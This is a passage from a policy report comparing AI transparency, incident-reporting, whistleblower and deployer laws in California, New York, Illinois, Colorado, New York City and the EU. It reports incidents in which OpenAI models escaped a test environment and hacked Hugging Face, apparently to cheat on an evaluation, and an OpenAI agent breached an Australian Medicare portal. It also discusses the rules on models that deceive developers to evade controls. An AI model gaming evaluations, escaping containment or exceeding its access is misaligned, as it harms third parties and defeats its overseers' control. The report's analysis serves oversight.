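The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. This may be because secretive companies are less willing to write a report, but some facts aren't public until a company reports them, and others are hard to find. The team used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies without their own reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company,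 it found something the human researchers had missed, though it also returned irrelevant material.

The better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which had been Microsoft. These are real losses of transparency, but such cases are too few to show how much the industry as a whole has changed.

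No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. A 2026 edition would be the first to cover a period in which the AI Office could fine companies for withholding a training-data summary. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's summary requirement to raise scores, and they aligned their 2025 indicators with the categories in the EU's summary template.

### What a high score means

The index measures disclosure, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well. IBM published safety scores for its Granite model that ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM would have earned the same point with scores half as good. The team also does not audit what companies report. Bommasani and colleagues describe the same weakness in social media, where companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check their transparency reports.

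Every indicator also counts equally. A developer gets one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for testing its model's risks before release, although the tests matter far more to the patient. A developer can sometimes earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

Different scoring rules can therefore produce very different results. *AI Transparency Atlas* scored xAI's documentation as about 80 percent complete, while the index gave the company 14 points out of 100. The index covers many facts about the company that model documentation normally leaves out, such as enterprise users and government contracts. A buyer like B would do better to look up the few indicators it cares about than to compare totals.

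IBM's 95 still shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about the largest developers. IBM put the total cost of one 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, so competitors had much less to gain from its details than from a leading model's.

The index also doesn't cover what companies disclose privately. The EU form includes many of the facts that are hardest to obtain for the index, such as training compute, energy use and the amount of data, but only regulators can see them. Mistral has signed the EU code, and it scored zero on all 34 upstream indicators in 2025. It could fully meet its documentation duties under the code and still earn almost none of those points beyond any for its public training-data summary.

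## Disclosing safety practices and reporting incidents

A model card describes a model but rarely commits its developer to anything. The state laws on frontier models require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing disasters and to follow it. They also require every frontier developer to report certain serious incidents to the state. The EU has comparable duties, but only the developer and the AI Office see most of the documents.

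Company A's models have so far been too small for the state laws to apply. Suppose A now trains its 400-billion-parameter model past 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue last year. It would then be a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, which all use those two thresholds.

### What SB 53 requires a developer to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the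 control of its developer or user. The triage assistant could send home 60 women with heart attacks over a year and still fall well outside this definition.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

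| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Public |
| Basic report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | Public |
| Summary of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments | Large frontier developers | In the same report | Public |
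| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The basic report lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and contact details. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough, so companies that already published good system cards probably had little to add.

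SB 53 lets Company A choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, without limiting risk or prescribing particular precautions. But A must then comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives A a reason to promise less. A court can tell whether A kept a promise to release no model until two outside laboratories have tested it for help with biological weapons, but would have a much harder time judging whether A kept a promise to "take appropriate measures".

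Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intent". That seems slightly unfair, since breaking a published commitment is punishable, but someone has to discover the breach first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

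The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The public learns least about models that developers use only internally. SB 53 requires a report when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company could use a new model internally for a year and publish nothing specific about it. The Office of Emergency Services would receive confidential summaries of any risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final amendments.

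### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's publishing duties copy California's almost word for word, but add that the developer must describe its practices "in detail". The bigger difference is in supervision. The New York State Senate bill creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which large developers must fund and register with. Privately held companies must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Operating without a current registration can cost $1,000 a day. The office can also write new rules without new legislation, for instance to require more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

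Illinois has a similar register and also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year and have a safety framework, which companies covered by SB 53 already need.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models with systemic risk, so it covered A's 400-billion-parameter model even before the extra training. A must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets out how signatories must meet these duties. They write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and send the office a report on each model, normally before release. They must always assess four risks. Three resemble those on California's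 list, and the fourth is harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public therefore gets more information in California, although the AI Office receives much more than California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it identically. The EU uses "serious incident", which covers far more.

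| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law | EU Article 55 and the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test for this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
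| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
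| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| What the public learns | Anonymous combined figures, yearly from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, from 2029 | No automatic publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

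New York and Illinois give companies less time to report an incident than California does, and the reporting period starts earlier. A company in California might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under the state laws, an event generally counts only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophe. If a thief copied a developer's entire model, the developer would have no duty to report it under these laws until the theft led to a death or an injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to events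 that already meet the definition. This is a strange design for a warning system, because near misses let a regulator learn with the least harm.

Suppose company B's triage assistant runs on company A's 400-billion-parameter model, and a patient with chest pain dies after the assistant advises her to wait. If A has signed the EU code, it has ten days to make an initial report after learning that its model was involved, though it may never learn this unless company B or hospital C tells it. None of the state laws would require a report, because A has not lost control of the model and one death does not meet their definition of a catastrophe.

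All three states fine only large frontier developers for failing to report incidents. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the statutes set no fine for them. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million in California, or 0.005 percent of revenue, and $600 million in the EU. California's maximum was $10 million until late amendments reduced it. New York's legislators had originally set theirs at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's law-firm alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

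### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

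SB 53 was in force, and its drafters had listed both hacking and loss of control among the dangers that worried them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state nevertheless said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI had lost control of the models, but the attack fell outside the statute's definition because no deaths or injuries were reported, there was no sign of damage near $1 billion, and nobody had stolen a model's parameters.

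The remaining category is deception. A regulator might have argued that the incident qualified, because models that leave a test environment to cheat have plainly got around their developer's controls, and the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. But the regulator would have had to show both that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that they had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

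The lower compute threshold that Anthropic proposes might have brought more models under SB 53, but an event would still have had to involve a death or an injury, or meet one of the other conditions, to count as an incident. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have helped either, even if they had already taken effect, because their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents.

The EU code comes closest to covering the case. It mentions cyberattacks and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that a company has not yet put on the EU market. If OpenAI had sent the AI Office a report, the public might not know.

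Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, its broader predecessor. The record supports him. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that rule than under SB 53.

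OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. After the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants developers to monitor models for events such as break-ins during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert's warning that such rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors might struggle to pay for them. Legislators could reduce that problem by applying the costly duties only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. They would also have to change the definition of an incident, because monitoring alone would not oblige developers to report what they find. The simplest amendment would require developers to report any serious unauthorised intrusion by a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

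In the second case, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

At least two months passed between the breach and the warning, far longer than California's 15-day deadline or New York's 72-hour one, although both would run only from when OpenAI learned of the breach. The incident also falls outside the state definition because its effects were minor. The EU code's five-day deadline could apply if the breach was serious enough, but it is doubtful how far EU duties extend to harm in Australia.

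Even a perfect report under any of these rules might not have reached the Australian government. Developers report to an office in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union, and the state statutes let officials decide whether to pass a report on. None of the rules in the table specifically requires the developer to tell the victim. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Requiring developers to promptly warn the owner of the affected system would have helped Australia more than any of the existing deadlines.

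### Whistleblower protections

When a company has no duty to report something, or ignores that duty, its staff may have to report it instead. SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

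Employees who are covered have fairly strong protection. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues and to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and brief their directors every quarter.

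California's whistleblower protections leave out too many people. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In July 2025 the bill still protected contractors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as also covering other outside collaborators. Legislators removed contractors late in the process. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises these amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

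California's general whistleblower law still protects employees in any job who report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, so "illusion" is too strong for the company's own staff. A product engineer at company A could, for example, report that A had broken its safety framework. She would be less protected if she reported something dangerous but legal, and that gap matters because the law leaves so much to the company. The criticism is much more convincing for contractors. A freelance tester whom A hired to attack its model might be the first to see the model deceive its developers, but SB 53 doesn't protect her from losing the contract if she reports it.

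Illinois also protects only covered employees, though they can also report to the state's emergency management agency. Its law lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees, and it doesn't list retaliation as a finable violation. An employee facing retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. But New York's Labor Law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it has covered many independent contractors since 2022. The freelance tester might therefore be better protected in New York than in California. The EU's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, to reports of violations.

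### Compliance in the first year

Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but outsiders can rarely check whether the developer follows it. Two think-tank reviews from autumn 2026 are more useful for understanding how the state laws are designed than for learning who has complied with them.

Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, aim to guide California's implementation of SB 53 rather than to grade companies. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, then tries to verify what they report. They conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to test models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their call for better incident information applies well to the Hugging Face case.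 The American Enterprise Institute views the existing approach more favourably and argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

The Carnegie writers know the law unusually well, but they also have ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties are a reason to want a review by people with less connection to the law or the companies, though they don't make the conclusions wrong, and the writers' willingness to list the law's gaps counts in their favour.

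The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports. Both will combine the figures and remove names. A report of no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, since neither of the year's best-known breaches appears to have met the definition of an incident. An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would eventually have provided better evidence, but legislators removed them before the bill passed.

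### Federal proposals and state law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and the competing proposals differ in what they would add to state law. Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

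The power to block a model's release would still go beyond SB 53, which lets California fine a developer but not stop a release. The weak point is the burden of proof, because a government that must show that catastrophe is imminent needs good evidence early, and the state reporting rules mostly produce it after the harm has happened.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would address one of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues identify. It would also cover work done before any release, which the public currently sees least. Other proposals include a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner and a draft called the Great American AI Act.

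The main argument for overriding state law is that many different rules would cost companies a lot without making anyone safer. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to Newsom, warned that about 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. A national law also makes sense for dangers that cross state lines, such as biological weapons. Federal agencies can compare a company's claims with classified information, which a state emergency office usually can't.

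For frontier safety, though, a patchwork of conflicting rules is still mostly a future risk. The three state laws share their definitions and most of their wording. A developer that sent one incident report to all four state recipients within 72 hours would meet every ordinary deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules are converging on four measures, including a safety framework. It suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that overrides them. This convergence also weakens the argument that companies urgently need relief from conflicting rules.

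States also acted because Congress had not, an argument Governor JB Pritzker made when he signed the Illinois law (Springfield Business Journal). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), which gives them influence over national practice. If Congress overrode their laws without passing something equally strong, developers would be left with only voluntary commitments. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

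A weak federal standard would also be harder to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes making SB 53 the national rule and quotes Newsom's view that it "does a little, not enough". Within a year of SB 53's signing, New York set a shorter deadline than California's and Illinois added audits. If Congress had made SB 53 the national ceiling in 2025, neither state could have done so, and California could not now change its definition in response to the Hugging Face attack.

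Congress could reduce duplication without overriding state laws. California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits. Companies would therefore avoid most of the repeated paperwork only if the federal law were strong enough to replace the state duties. This approach seems better than a general override, at least until Congress passes a law that covers near misses and requires developers to warn the people whose systems their models have entered.

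## What organisations that deploy AI must do

Developers depend on deployers such as hospital C to tell them when a system fails. The EU AI Act also gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties. EU lawmakers postponed these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

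The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced the postponement, which took effect six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers said they postponed the deadline because technical standards and national supervision were running late. That is a fair reason to give company B more time, since it has to build the assistant to those standards, but a weaker one for hospital C, which can keep logs and inform patients without them.

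High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Hospital C's duties under the AI Act

Suppose C is a public hospital in the EU, the new rules apply, and the assistant counts as an emergency patient triage system. Under Article 26, C must follow B's instructions for use. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains that these must cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and human oversight. A deployer that changes a system's purpose, substantially modifies it or puts its own brand on it takes on the provider's much heavier duties. Renaming the assistant "Ask Hospital C" could therefore make C responsible for those duties.

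C must assign oversight to people with the right skills, training and authority. This is hard to do for a chatbot that patients use at home at night. If B's instructions require a nurse to check every chest-pain conversation within ten minutes, C needs a nurse on duty all night who can call patients back. A broader duty to train staff in AI has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Employers must now support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

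C must also monitor the assistant and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. One hospital may have too few cases to reveal a pattern. If 40 women a month ask about chest pain and 5 percent of them are having a heart attack, six months of logs will include 12 heart attacks. If the assistant told three of those women to wait, C could not tell whether the cause was bias or chance. If B had 50 such hospitals as customers, their logs would include 600 heart attacks, enough to compare women with men. The hospitals would have to match the logs with patients' later diagnoses. The Omnibus lets deployers use sensitive data, such as health records, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary.

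So it's important that C reports what it finds. If C identifies a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately tell B and then the supervisory authority. If C has reason to think that the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must report this and stop using the assistant. Article 26 doesn't require C to tell company A.

Article 27 requires C to assess how the assistant could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. C must describe how and how often it will use the assistant, whom the assistant could harm and how, who will oversee the assistant, and what C will do if something goes wrong. C must then notify the authority of the results. If C is a public authority, it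 must also put a summary in an EU database.

The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. They can refer to the data protection assessments they already write instead of repeating them. The questionnaire should prompt C to consider women as an affected group, but C will have little to write about the assistant's accuracy for women unless B has tested it.

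C must tell patients that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If a decision seriously affects a patient in a way she considers harmful, Article 86 lets her ask C for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers only decisions that the deployer makes, so if the assistant advised her to wait and she stayed at home, C might argue that the decision was hers.

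The patient's position also depends on why the assistant is high-risk. If it is high-risk only because it is a medical device, C does not have the duties described here to inform, assess the impact on rights or explain, because the Act imposes them only for the uses on its list.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with certain AI-made content, whether or not the system is high-risk. Lawmakers did not postpone most of this article.

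| Situation | Who must act | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person talks to an AI system | Provider | It is obvious that the system is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider, by adding a machine-readable mark | Help with standard editing; no substantial change to the user's material | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
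| An organisation uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic or satirical work | 2 August 2026 |
| An organisation publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Someone has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
| An organisation uses AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Deployer | Some lawful uses against crime | 2 August 2026 |

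The other four duties also have exceptions for some lawful uses against crime.

For the triage assistant, B must build in the notice, and the patient must see it no later than her first exchange. C itself must label any AI-written advice it publishes on flu vaccines, unless a doctor has reviewed the text and the hospital takes editorial responsibility. This exception is sensible if the review is real, but readers can't tell how long the doctor spent on it.

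According to the European Commission, national authorities enforce these rules for most systems, while the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a chatbot that A sold under its own name, and a national authority would supervise B's assistant. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

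### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that legislators first delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

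Colorado's new law requires less of deployers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the requirement for impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people affected by an automated system. The law covers technology that uses personal data and has more than a trivial influence on decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services.

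Suppose hospital C, in Colorado, uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. It must tell applicants about the software beforehand. A prominent notice on its jobs page is enough. If it rejects an applicant on 11 January 2027, it has until 10 February to explain to her in plain language what the decision was and what role the software played. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data the software used. She can have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review.

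The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But C only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 5,000 applicants might well argue that it isn't commercially reasonable to review every rejection.

The law gives the patient with chest pain much less protection. It exempts health-care providers that operate in Colorado and are subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in decisions about employment. It also exempts companies such as B for their services to those providers. C would only have to give its patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, plus some details if software helps decide who gets financial assistance. A patient whom the assistant wrongly told to wait could therefore not ask for a human review under this law,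 although a rejected nurse could.

| | EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice to people | Yes | Yes, before use |
| Explanation | On request, with the main elements of the decision | Within 30 days of a bad outcome, with the system's role |
| Human involvement | Trained people oversee the system | Review of one decision on request, if commercially reasonable |
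| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | None |
| Records | Logs for at least six months | Proof of compliance for three years |
| Patients of hospital C | Covered | Mostly exempt |

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 most violators will get 60 days to correct a violation before they can be sued. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers employers, landlords, lenders and insurers across the state.

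### What happened under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 and provides the best evidence of how deployers respond to a disclosure duty. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum result, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool even if the audit finds large differences between groups.

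The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 of 60 men (50 percent) and 84 of 210 women (40 percent), the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5 percent) had posted an audit, and only 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice.

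These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and job seekers can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score. An employer without a posted audit might also use no tool or still be looking for an auditor, and one without a posted notice might have emailed it to candidates. Outsiders therefore can't count the employers that break the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

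Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent, because a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues point out that such a case could cost far more than the maximum fine, which at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year.

The audits that employers did publish are hard to rely on. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports. Just over half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Employers may pool data from everyone who uses a tool, so an employer's audit can include few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and in one case the scores came from a random number generator.

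Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women. The ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.54 if none of them advanced and rise to 1.19 if all of them did. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28 percent.

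New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but its hotline misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city agency has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

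Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law made some employers avoid AI hiring tools even without enforcement. It is hard to know whether avoiding them helped applicants, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

The city could fix much of the null-compliance problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement, even if the statement is only "we use no such tool" or "we use one, but a manager gives it little weight". Failing to file would then be a violation, and the city could investigate false statements. The EU has a similar rule for providers. If B claims that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, it must document its reasoning and register the system. Colorado sets a lower threshold than New York, since a tool counts if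 it is more than a trivial factor in the decision. But as in New York, the deployer makes the first judgement and files nothing if it decides that the law doesn't apply.

### Answering for a model the deployer cannot inspect

New York placed its duties on employers partly because it had no power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither an employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's model or training data. Hospital C has the same problem, and B can't inspect A's model either.

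Some of C's duties don't require any access to the model. C can staff the night shift, follow up patients and report deaths. It depends on B for accuracy figures and for an account of what the assistant did in a particular case. A good contract would give C:

- test results by sex and age, on patients like its own, before it buys the assistant and before each update
- the right to stay on the old version while it checks the new one
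- full copies of the logs, which probably sit on B's servers
- a deadline for B to investigate C's reports and pass them to A
- permission to let an outside auditor test the assistant.

A large hospital group could probably negotiate all of this, but a small hospital will get B's standard terms, so it would be better for the law to require most of it. Colorado's law requires some of it. Developers must give deployers the known limits, the categories of training data, instructions for monitoring and human review, and notice of important updates, and must tell them if they withhold information the deployers need. This would help C with its hiring software, but not with the triage assistant, because of the health-care exemption. The law may not cover a company like A, because a component maker doesn't count as a developer if it doesn't know that someone has built its component into such a system.

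Colorado also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination, so a software company couldn't use its standard terms to pass the cost of a biased tool on to C. The AI Act requires B to have a written agreement with suppliers such as A, covering the information and technical access B needs to comply. Neither law specifically requires anyone to test the assistant on women with chest pain. Requiring B to publish test results by sex and age would probably help C more than any further duty on C.

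No contract can guarantee a full explanation of a single answer, because even A's engineers may not know why the model told this patient to wait. The model can generate a reason if asked, but it may not be the real one. C could still tell the patient which version she used, what she typed, whether a nurse checked the answer, and how often that version has been wrong about patients like her.

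## Deciding how much disclosure to require

A law could make company B publish how often the triage assistant misses heart attacks in women. It could also demand dozens of other facts about models and data, so its drafters must decide which are worth requiring. Some would mainly help company A's rivals, and others would go unread. In the United States, the drafters should also expect a lawsuit, because xAI is arguing in a federal appeals court that California can't demand even a general summary of training data.

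### Why companies disclose too little

In theory, companies will disclose the quality of their data even if no law requires it. Suppose hospitals can't tell a model trained on good medical data from one trained on bad data, so they pay the same for both. The developer with the best data then has a reason to say so and charge more. The second-best developer has a reason to follow, so that buyers don't mistake its data for the worst. This continues until only the developer with the worst data stays silent.

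This works only if buyers can check what developers tell them, and hospital C can't check A's data. A dishonest developer could make the same claims as an honest one, so A would earn little by spending an extra $5 million on medical records. Penalties for false statements would make A's claims more believable.

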